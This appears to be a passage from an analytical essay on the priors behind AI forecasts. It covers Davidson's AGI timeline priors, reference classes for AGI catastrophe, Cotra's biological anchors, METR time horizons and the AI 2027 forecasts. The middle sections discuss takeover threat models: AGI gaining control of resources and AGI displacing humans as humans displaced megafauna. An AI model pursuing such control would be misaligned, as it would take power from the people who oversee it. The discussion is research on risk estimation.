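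### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort because the field was far larger in 2020 than in 1956. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of a trial.

One way to define a trial is as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI. This definition uses a percentage because nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI needs. If every researcher-year counted as a trial, the model would give an exponentially growing field the same chance of success each year, even after a thousand years of failure.

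He sets the first-trial probability by assuming that the calendar-year forecast would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, so each year contains as many trials as two and a half years in a typical field. The 65 years of failure therefore count as about 161, and the sixteen years to 2036 as about 40. The formula gives a chance of (299 + 161)/(299 + 161 + 40), or 92%, that AGI does not arrive by 2036, and so an 8% chance that it does. Counting the extra effort raises the forecast overall, because the effort after 2020 raises it more than the effort before 2020 lowers it.

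His other definition is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop an AI system. Computing became about a hundred billion times cheaper between 1956 and 2020, and he expected the price to fall by another factor of a hundred by 2036 while spending grew. Four ways of turning this into a forecast give between 11% and 22%, and he averages them to get 15%.

Part of this increase comes from a later start date. Half the weight goes to versions in which no system could have been AGI until developers used about 10^21 operations, his rough estimate of what a human brain does in two weeks. The largest system of 2020 used about 300 times that many, so these versions include very few failures. This may well be the right way to think about compute, but it depends on a theory about what AGI requires, which the calendar-year version avoids.

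Davidson then combines the versions, giving each an initial weight and reducing the weight of those that had strongly expected AGI by 2020.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
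| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He says he chose the weights by intuition. One of his reviewers, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, was uncomfortable with using any single probability distribution for this kind of uncertainty. The ends of the range, 1% and 18%, come from making several debatable choices that all push the estimate in the same direction, so the range is not a statistical confidence interval.

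### Five more years without AGI

By the end of 2025, 70 yearly trials had failed and eleven remained until the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of no AGI by then is now (299 + 70)/(299 + 70 + 11), or 369/380. The chance that AGI arrives by then has fallen from 4.2% to 2.9%.

This fall comes almost entirely from having fewer years left in which AGI could arrive. Learning that AGI is difficult has little effect, since it has only lowered the chance for the next single year from 1/365 to 1/370. The years past and the years remaining always add up to 81, so the denominator stays at 380. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/380 at the end of 2020 and is 11/380 now, and it falls by 1/380 with each further year without AGI.

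Davidson's combined model behaves the same way. In 2021 he calculated that its central estimate would drop from 8.0% to 4.6% for someone who could already rule out AGI before the end of 2025.

Forecasters who followed the field moved in the other direction. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the forecast date for a 50% chance that machines outdo people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. The two shifts are consistent because Davidson's isolated forecaster, by design, knows nothing about what AI systems can do, how they work or what experts expect. She therefore lacks evidence available to someone who has seen language models learn to write software.

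Davidson thought in 2021 that some of the excluded evidence counted against AGI in the next few years, because the systems of the time were clearly a long way from running a company or doing scientific research. Expert surveys and estimates based on computing power, which were also excluded, pointed to higher chances over the following decades. He also concedes that his model counts rapid growth in a field's funding and number of researchers only as additional trials. Such growth is also a sign of progress, because people put more money and researchers into a field when it is going well.

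The prior is still useful for working out how strong the newer evidence must be to justify a given forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts implied a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. For that date, the yearly version of Davidson's model now gives 14/383, or 3.7%. Moving from 3.7% to 20% requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 6.6, which is reasonable for several years of visible progress. The two definitions of AGI differ somewhat, and Davidson's is stricter on cost. Moving from 2.9% to 50% for AGI by 2036 would require a ratio of about 34.

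### Whether there was ever a first trial

Many readers find the set-up artificial. In a discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum copy of Epoch AI's explainer, one commenter calls a constant chance of success per trial "obvious nonsense". The commenter argues that the earliest attempts at any particular invention had practically no chance, and that success became almost inevitable once people had the right materials and theory. The commenter concludes that it makes no sense to ask for the first trial's probability of success, let alone to base the chances of every later trial on it.

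Another commenter gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of plant materials as filaments for his light bulb, any of which might have worked. The critic replies that this describes only a short period near the end of the light bulb's development. Ancient Greek inventors could have worked on electric light for centuries without success, and others had made working bulbs decades before Edison improved them. The critic has the stronger historical argument. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* includes a similar objection, that the chance of AGI should rise over time because technology improves.

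Davidson agrees that nobody could have built AGI in the first three years. He replies that a forecaster doesn't need to believe in the trials, because the four inputs determine a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take, and the forecaster can judge that distribution directly. On this view, the first-trial probability is only the starting height of the distribution's curve. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability of AGI arriving in a given year, as seen from 1956, starts at 1/300 and falls to about a quarter of that after three centuries.

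One can test the reply by changing the assumption about how AGI is achieved while keeping the 25% chance of success in the first hundred years. If AGI requires two unrelated achievements, each with a first-trial probability of about 1/100, the chance of achieving both in 1956 is about 1 in 10,000. The chance of achieving both is 15.5% by the end of 2020 and 20.0% by the end of 2036. For someone who knows only that at least one had not been achieved by the end of 2020, the chance that both will be achieved by the end of 2036 is (20.0 − 15.5)/(100 − 15.5), or 5.3%.

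We can also test the critic's view. Suppose AGI was impossible for the first twenty years and will arrive as soon as some threshold is crossed, which is equally likely to happen in any of the next 320 years. At the end of 2020, 275 of those years were left, so the chance that AGI arrives in the following sixteen years is 16/275.

| How AGI comes about | Chance in 1956 | Chance in the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, given none by 2020 |
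|---|---|---|---|
| Constant but unknown chance each year | 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| Two separate achievements | About 1/10,000 | 25% | 5.3% |
| A hundred separate achievements | Almost none | 25% | 6.9% |
| Sharp threshold at an unknown date | None | 25% | 5.8% |

The figure for a hundred achievements is Davidson's. The chance for 1956 ranges from 1/300 to zero, but the forecasts for 2036 differ by at most a factor of two, which is about what Davidson says to expect from any reasonable alternative. He therefore successfully answers the objection that the forecast depends on an imaginary first trial.

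It succeeds only for someone who has no idea where the threshold is. Davidson's model cannot represent the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 and is unlikely before or after, and he thinks nobody in his forecaster's position could justify such a belief. That seems right for a person isolated since 1956. But a person who can examine current systems may have good reason to think that the threshold is close, or that some necessary piece is still missing, and the smooth curve describes her knowledge poorly.

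The reply also shifts the disagreement to whether 25% is the right figure. The forecast made at the end of 2020 is 8.9% if a field like AI has a 50% chance of reaching its central goal within a century, and 0.8% if that chance is 5%. Nothing about beta distributions favours either figure, so the choice depends on which past projects resemble the attempt to build AGI and how many of the failures were recorded.

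## Reference classes for catastrophe from AI

A forecaster who bases her prior on past cases has to decide which cases resemble the new one. The logician John Venn described the difficulty in 1866. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis, and asked whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should go there. This is an example of the reference class problem, which arises because every case belongs to many classes and an outcome can have a different frequency in each.

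The laws of probability don't determine which reference class to use. In John Venn's example, nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. Suppose 1,000 Englishmen and 1,000 people with consumption have moved there, and 50 people belong to both groups. Venn's frequencies could hold whether all 50 benefited or none did. In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But if nobody kept separate records for Englishmen with consumption, the remaining classes are Englishmen and people with consumption, and neither is narrower than the other.

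Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects other accounts of probability as well as those that define it as frequency. A Bayesian can have a credence about a particular person without naming a class, but she must still decide which facts about that person should guide it. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly argues that in medicine, treating a patient's risk as the doctor's credence doesn't remove the difficulty.

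Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that there is a reference class problem. He argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and turns them into a number. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because that was the frequency among women with the same genetic mutation. A different method might have given a different number, and neither would be her one true risk. Höltgen thinks people should choose a method that is likely to be calibrated on the cases they care about, meaning that its forecasts add up to the number of events that happen.

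This works well for an insurer with thousands of customers. Suppose a method's forecasts are 20 percentage points too high on average across a large population. By Höltgen's formula, at most about 0.4% of samples of 500 forecasts would make the error look smaller than 5 points. For a sample of one forecast, the limit is 99%, so a single result shows almost nothing about the method.

Höltgen concedes that we can't expect calibration when someone makes only a few grave decisions. He adds that a method's good record elsewhere still gives some reason to trust it. But using such a record to support a 5% estimate of AI catastrophe raises the reference class problem again, because the forecaster has to say which earlier forecasts were of the same kind.

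### Where the outside view has worked

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) distinguish the inside view, in which a forecaster works from the details of a plan and imagines how it will unfold, from the outside view, in which the forecaster looks at how similar cases turned out. They argue that people tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

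Kahneman once joined a team that expected to write a school textbook in about two years. A colleague then recalled that many comparable teams had given up and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight years. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the accuracy of that comparison a fluke. He claims only that the outside view gives a roughly correct answer "if the reference class is properly chosen".

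Controlled studies give better evidence. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes one in which people who had made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who had only been asked for a date expected to finish four days before. On average, both groups finished three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before, as they said they had with similar work in the past.

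The method has also spread to large building projects. According to *The outside view*, planners typically overestimate demand for new railways by 51%, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg's database of past projects has informed decisions about the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's advice to use the method alongside traditional ones.

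Much of the evidence on forecasting world politics comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, who found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training course of less than an hour that began with how to find comparison classes. The course improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11% in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. It also taught other habits, so base rates may explain only part of the improvement.

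Even the long-range tests used questions with plenty of precedent. *Long range subjective probability* analyzes forecasts Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about changes to national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. It focuses on these topics to give forecasters a "sporting chance", because such changes are slow and rare and have known antecedents. A forecaster could look up how often borders had moved before, but has no similar record of species building something more intelligent than themselves.

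### Six classes and their figures

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* explains in full the exercise that used six groups of past cases to put the prior for human extinction from AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The table gives the fifty-year figures.

| Reference class | Measure | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species or genera that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
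| Known extinction threats | Chance that an asteroid, a biological attack or another such threat ends humanity | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that a new one causes extinction, given that none has so far | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of 8 billion deaths, extrapolated from reported incidents | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect, or chance that a defect kills the user | 1 in 5 billion to 58.5% | 2.3% |
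| States and firms | Share of resources they control | 4.7% to 50% | 20% |

The classes vary in what they measure. The 58.5% is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, while the 1 in 5 billion is a rough estimate of the chance of dying from defective meat. Freitas-Groff considers product defects and current AI systems the least informative classes for extinction. None of the curves he fitted to deaths from AI incidents passed a statistical test of fit.

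States and firms provide no figure for extinction. He includes them because they are arguably more intelligent than any individual, and their share of the world's resources suggests how much AGI might come to control. Combining this class with others, he gets a prior of between 5% and 60% for AGI's share of the resources humans now control. He was surprised that this was so much higher than his prior for extinction.

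The species class has its own reference class problem, because the figure depends on whether one looks at humans alone or averages over their relatives, and on whether one counts species or genera (groups of related species). About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out shortly after humans arrived. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, no other ape or primate has caused an extinction.

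| Newly dominant animal | Share of megafauna species lost | Share of megafauna genera lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 67% |
| Average great ape (8 species, 4 genera) | 6.3% | 17% |
| Average primate (450 species, 72 genera) | 0.11% | 0.93% |

All six figures are based on the same extinctions, yet the highest is about 600 times the lowest. His overall range runs from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6. The top matches the 17% for great ape genera, and the bottom is nearly twice the average for known extinction threats. Most of the figures cover the fifty years after AGI arrives, so anyone who doubts AGI will arrive soon should give a lower probability of extinction by 2070.

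Freitas-Groff also combined the extinction figures, giving the most weight to the species class and the next most to known threats. The weighted arithmetic mean was 3.75%, but the geometric mean of the odds was 0.03%. If the weights are a forecaster's credences that each class gives the right chance, coherence requires the arithmetic mean, so even a modest credence in the human analogy leads to a substantial risk estimate.

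### What counts as a threatening invention

No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the frequency in that class is zero and a prior has to supply the rest. Freitas-Groff uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which amounts to half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is

0.5 / (n + 1).

From a list of historic inventions, he picked out those for which he could construct a story of an extinction-like catastrophe. Counting each invention separately gives about 81 and a prior of 0.6%. Grouping them into distinct categories leaves 9 and gives a prior of 5%. He also estimated the number from the share of today's emerging technologies that could plausibly threaten extinction, which gives about 7 inventions and a prior of 6.3%. The table compares his prior with two others.

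| Prior | 7 inventions | 9 inventions | 81 inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6.3% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Laplace's uniform prior | 11% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| One virtual success, and a 1 in 1,000 chance for the first invention | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.09% |

The first two priors imply a 50% chance that the first threatening invention would end humanity, so a forecaster's current estimate depends heavily on how many inventions she counts. The third prior starts with a low chance of extinction, so the count hardly matters. Freitas-Groff thinks his figures are probably too high for this reason and suggests treating them as an upper bound.

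The historical record does little to settle which prior is right. If each invention had carried a 40% risk of extinction, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving nine of them. Nine survivals are therefore strong evidence against risks of 40% or more, but they barely distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%.

### Reference-class tennis

Yudkowsky complains that people who appeal to the outside view often end up playing "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. His essay gives three examples about self-improving AI:

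- A commenter put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true.
- Robin Hanson compared it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth. He projected that the next such period would see the economy double every week or two.
- Yudkowsky's own choice would be the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which anyone who expected things to go on roughly as before would have looked foolish.

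Whatever happens, the person whose prediction comes true can say afterwards that AI belonged in their class all along.

Yudkowsky objects even more to using the outside view as a reason to stop listening. If a student who always finishes essays a day before the deadline explains why the next one will be different, we can reasonably ignore the explanation, because the next essay is much like the many before it. But he argues that studies of homework and shopping don't justify ignoring arguments about how self-improving AI would work, because AI doesn't belong to any class of cases we have already observed.

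Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent years debating the subject and was not trying to end the discussion. He sees the outside and inside views as ends of a continuum. People nearer the outside end rely on surface features that have proved useful in many settings, while those nearer the inside end rely on concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and on longer chains of inference. Hanson thinks arguments from such concepts are often weak, and he wants to see how well the concepts have worked for others. That demand is reasonable, but it makes a reference class one argument among several, and Yudkowsky was objecting to people who treat it as conclusive.

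Freitas-Groff agrees that reference classes should start a conversation, and suggests updating from them according to how strong the other arguments are. He is less troubled by disputes over which class to use, because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of estimates shows which analogy a person needs to defend a high or low probability.

The adversarial collaboration on AI risk is a good test of this reply. Its sceptics finished at 0.12% and its concerned participants at 20%. The sceptics' figure is close to the 0.11% for an average primate and about twice the highest figure for any known extinction threat. The 20% lies above Freitas-Groff's whole range, and among his estimates based on actual extinctions, only the share of large animals that died out after humans arrived is higher. A concerned forecaster who wants support from history therefore has to argue that AGI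 would affect humans roughly as humans affected mammoths, and a sceptic has to explain why it would not. These claims are easier to argue about than the probabilities alone.

The spread across reference classes depends on which classes one person thought of and how finely he divided them, so it doesn't measure how uncertain a forecaster should be about AI. If he added ten more kinds of cosmic disaster and weighted every entry equally, the average would fall, even though no one had learned anything about AI.

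### Choosing a better class

A good reference class contains cases produced by the same causes as the new one. Yudkowsky's test is whether the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. A student's next essay passes because the same habits produce it as produced the earlier ones. AGI fails for every class in the table, but not always for the same reason.

Freitas-Groff thinks the analogy between AGI and the humans who killed off mammoths may hold even though AGI would be unlikely to kill in the same way, since in both cases a newcomer could take over an environment without regard for whoever already lived there. Humans wiped out 62 to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. If the speed of arrival explains the difference, the higher figures fit a sudden jump in AI capabilities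 and the lower ones fit gradual progress. One objection to the whole analogy is that people will design AGI and may be able to shape its goals, whereas mammoths had no influence over human goals.

The class of known extinction threats has the opposite weakness. An asteroid has no goals, and it is hard to kill every human by accident. This class will therefore seem far too reassuring to someone who expects AGI to act as an agent, and more reasonable to someone who expects it to remain a tool. AI experts in Field's survey were divided over whether AGI would be an agent or a tool.

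Narrowing a reference class makes its members more alike but leaves fewer of them. The class of animals with general intelligence comparable to ours has one member, and nobody can estimate a frequency reliably from one case.

A forecaster should also fix the class before she knows what answer it gives. If she first settles on 1% and then finds a class with a frequency of 1%, the class adds no support. To avoid this, she can write down a rule for membership and let someone else count the cases. For threatening inventions, the rule might include every technology that a leading scientist of the time publicly warned could end humanity. Freitas-Groff instead chose inventions and weights by judgement, but he published his spreadsheet so that others could change both.

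If a forecaster fixes a rule for selecting the reference class in advance, she can't adjust the class to suit her conclusion, but she still has to choose the rule. Whether she counts inventions that scientists feared, species that outcompeted others or projects that went wrong depends on what she thinks would make AI dangerous. She therefore needs at least a rough inside view of AI before she can take an outside view.

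## Prior assumptions in models that extrapolate AI progress

A forecaster can take an inside view of AI by measuring its past rate of improvement and extrapolating from it. These data largely take the place of the reference class used in the outside view. But they stop at the present, so she still has to assume what shape the curve will take afterwards and which point on it corresponds to the event she is forecasting.

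### Guessing the compute from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much compute it would take to train an AI system capable of this with 2020 methods, and when someone would be able to afford that much. Nobody knew the compute requirement, so she used six estimates from biology, which she called anchors, and weighted them by how plausible she found them.

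| Source of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|
| What a human brain computes while growing up | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that gets quick feedback on its actions | 20% |
| The same network with slower feedback | 30% |
| The same network with very slow feedback | 15% |
| A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Everything that nervous systems computed during evolution | 10% |
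| More than any of these | 10% |

After adding assumptions about hardware prices, budgets and better algorithms, Cotra got a median of about 2050 for the arrival of transformative AI. The weights she gave her biological anchors are a prior, and she had no experimental basis for giving evolution 10% rather than 3%. These weights matter a great deal because a brain takes about 10^24 operations to grow up, while evolution took about 10^41. Cotra also spread her credence over orders of magnitude, and indifference alone cannot justify choosing a logarithmic scale.

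Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and computers use resources so differently that the needs of one are almost no evidence of the needs of the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted AGI for the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also pointed out that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used a comparison with the brain to predict human-level AI by about 2010.

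The objection is stronger against any single anchor than against a mixture that covers seventeen orders of magnitude. However, the date such a mixture produces depends largely on the weights given to each anchor. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report mainly to set rough bounds on when such AI might arrive.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had lowered her threshold to AI that could automate AI research and now found the quick-feedback anchor more plausible, but neither change came from a new measurement of the brain.

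Compute-based reasoning has had mixed success since then. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent gains. Cotra had assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed for a given ability every two to three years. At a halving every two and a half years, 10^26 operations in 2026 can do what about 5 × 10^26 could in 2020. If the requirement instead fell by a factor of three each year, the 2020 equivalent would be about 7 × 10^28, roughly 140 times as many. Compute still matters (Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research), but forecasters can't turn a compute threshold into a date without also knowing how fast algorithms will improve.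 The anchors can't be tested until someone builds the kind of system they describe.

### Measuring task length instead

Most recent forecasts extend a trend in what AI can do. The usual choice is METR's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the form

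chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times, like new contractors, don't know the project.

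The measured speed of the trend depends on the start date. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the choice of tasks, as METR's older set gave 165 days for the period since 2023. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

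### Three curves through the same point

A forecaster might want to know how long AI will take to progress from one-day tasks to one-year tasks. A working year has about 2,000 hours, 250 times as many as an 8-hour working day, so task length must double about eight times. At seven months per doubling, that would take 56 months.

She might instead expect each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, then n doublings take

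d × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

With d at 7 and n at 8, this is about 40 months. As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10 × d, so the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. Forecasters call such growth superexponential. The table uses the more recent doubling times and adds a curve on which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last.

| First doubling | Months from a day to a year: constant | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer | Months until infinity (10% shorter) |
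|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 56 | 40 | 80 | 70 |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | 34 | 25 | 49 | 43 |
| 3.6 months | 29 | 21 | 41 | 36 |

One argument for an infinite horizon is that an AI that could do everything people can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite by definition. Another is that the step from one-year to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than the step from one hour to two. Neither argument supports 10% in particular. Using 5% instead doubles the time until the horizon becomes infinite, from 36 months to 72 in the last row.

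The forecaster also has to choose a threshold, and how much that choice matters depends on the curve. In the next table, the horizon starts at 40 hours and its first doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Threshold | Constant | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year tasks | 20 months | 16 months | 26 months |
| Ten-year tasks | 32 months | 22 months | 49 months |
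| Hundred-year tasks | 44 months | 26 months | 80 months |

Raising the threshold from one year to a hundred years makes the forecast date only ten months later for someone who expects doubling times to shorten, but four and a half years later for someone who expects them to lengthen.

Whether progress counts as accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. If n is the number of doublings so far, the curve that reaches infinity after 70 months is a straight line on the scale 1 − 0.9^n, rising by 1/70 a month. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal units, as a thermometer does, so the data can rank models but not show how much better one is than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, supports this with METR's data. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard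 for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Other measures differ even more. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss, the error its models make in predicting text before any further training, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. Two indices that combine many test scores show no matching change, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Someone who extrapolated the loss and someone who extrapolated an index would disagree about whether 2026 was an unusual year. The choice of scale affects which curve seems natural to extend, though not when AI will be able to do a given job.

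### AI 2027 and its critics

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its dates came from a model that forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. One of the model's two methods extended METR's trend. That method gave roughly equal weight to a constant doubling time and to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and less weight to a slowdown. The model then added a further speed-up from AI's own contribution to research.

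That June the pseudonymous critic titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the superexponential curve had little justification and largely determined the forecast. On such a curve, the date when the time horizon becomes infinite depends only on the length of the current doubling and how quickly doublings shorten. If the current doubling takes 4.5 months and each one is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in 45 months, whether it is now an hour or a second. Measurements of what AI can do now therefore hardly affect the forecast. Titotal also found that the curve fitted earlier data badly when run backwards, and that a graph the team had shared did not match the model.

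Lifland accepted several of the corrections and revised the model. He still thought superexponential growth was plausible, and said that the team's forecasts had never been based on the model alone. The 10% was an assumption that strongly affected the dates, but a constant doubling time is also an assumption, and nobody had shown that it deserved all the probability.

In December 2025, the team replaced the model with one that relates the horizon to effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. The new model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The median forecasts changed quickly.

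| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April revision. METR's new data led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this second change brings the forecast date forward by about six months. It may have been a good decision, but it revised his prior about the required horizon, which METR's measurements don't determine.

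Even with those numbers, a constant doubling time would have given September 2029 rather than mid-2028. The record 80% horizon that spring was an hour and a half, and getting from there to a working year takes 10.4 doublings of four months each. The difference of about a year presumably comes from the model's assumptions that progress will speed up.

By August the team was unhappy with the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that disagreement about superexponential growth can produce "vastly different predictions". They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that an Automated Coder would require 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. For uplift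 minus one to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

This makes the threshold less important, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds only about three and a half months. It also makes the present value more important. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for uplift is 1.04, from a study that METR, which ran it, thought had understated the effect. Reaching the threshold from 1.04 takes 8.9 doublings, which delays the date to the spring of 2030. Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. This agreement is some reassurance, but less than three independent forecasts would give, because the same three people chose the inputs.

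### A surprise in November

In early November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's best guess was that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

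The team responded by keeping only the model's runs in which the speed-up occurred. Those runs gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point where a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and everyone on the team now expects the milestone in 2027.

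Discarding the runs that don't fit is ordinary conditionalization, and it is sound if the model is right. But an observation that the model made very unlikely is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster gave the model an 80% chance of being broadly right, and thought the speed-up had a 4% chance if the model was broadly right and a 40% chance if it wasn't. After the speed-up, her credence in the model should fall to 29%. She should then give limited weight to February 2027, which comes from the few runs that were fast enough. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

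The speed-up is itself uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers another reading of the public data. On this reading, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If the same change caused both speed-ups and only reached Anthropic later, each company has sped up once, and there is much less reason to expect this speed-up to lead to another.

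### Checks on a prior about curves

METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons measured up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a type of curve that reaches infinity in finite time. An S-shaped curve, which levels off, is harder to test because its early part looks just like an exponential, and tiny differences in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. Forecasters can therefore use fit to reject some curves for past progress, but not to rule out a slowdown next year.

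A stricter test is to fit each curve to some of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributes to reasoning models. But acceleration need not mean a superexponential curve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a single increase in the growth rate in April 2024, when its index of capabilities began to grow about 90% faster. Over a few years, a single increase looks similar to a steadily shortening doubling time, but only the steadily shortening doubling time makes the curve reach infinity in a finite time.

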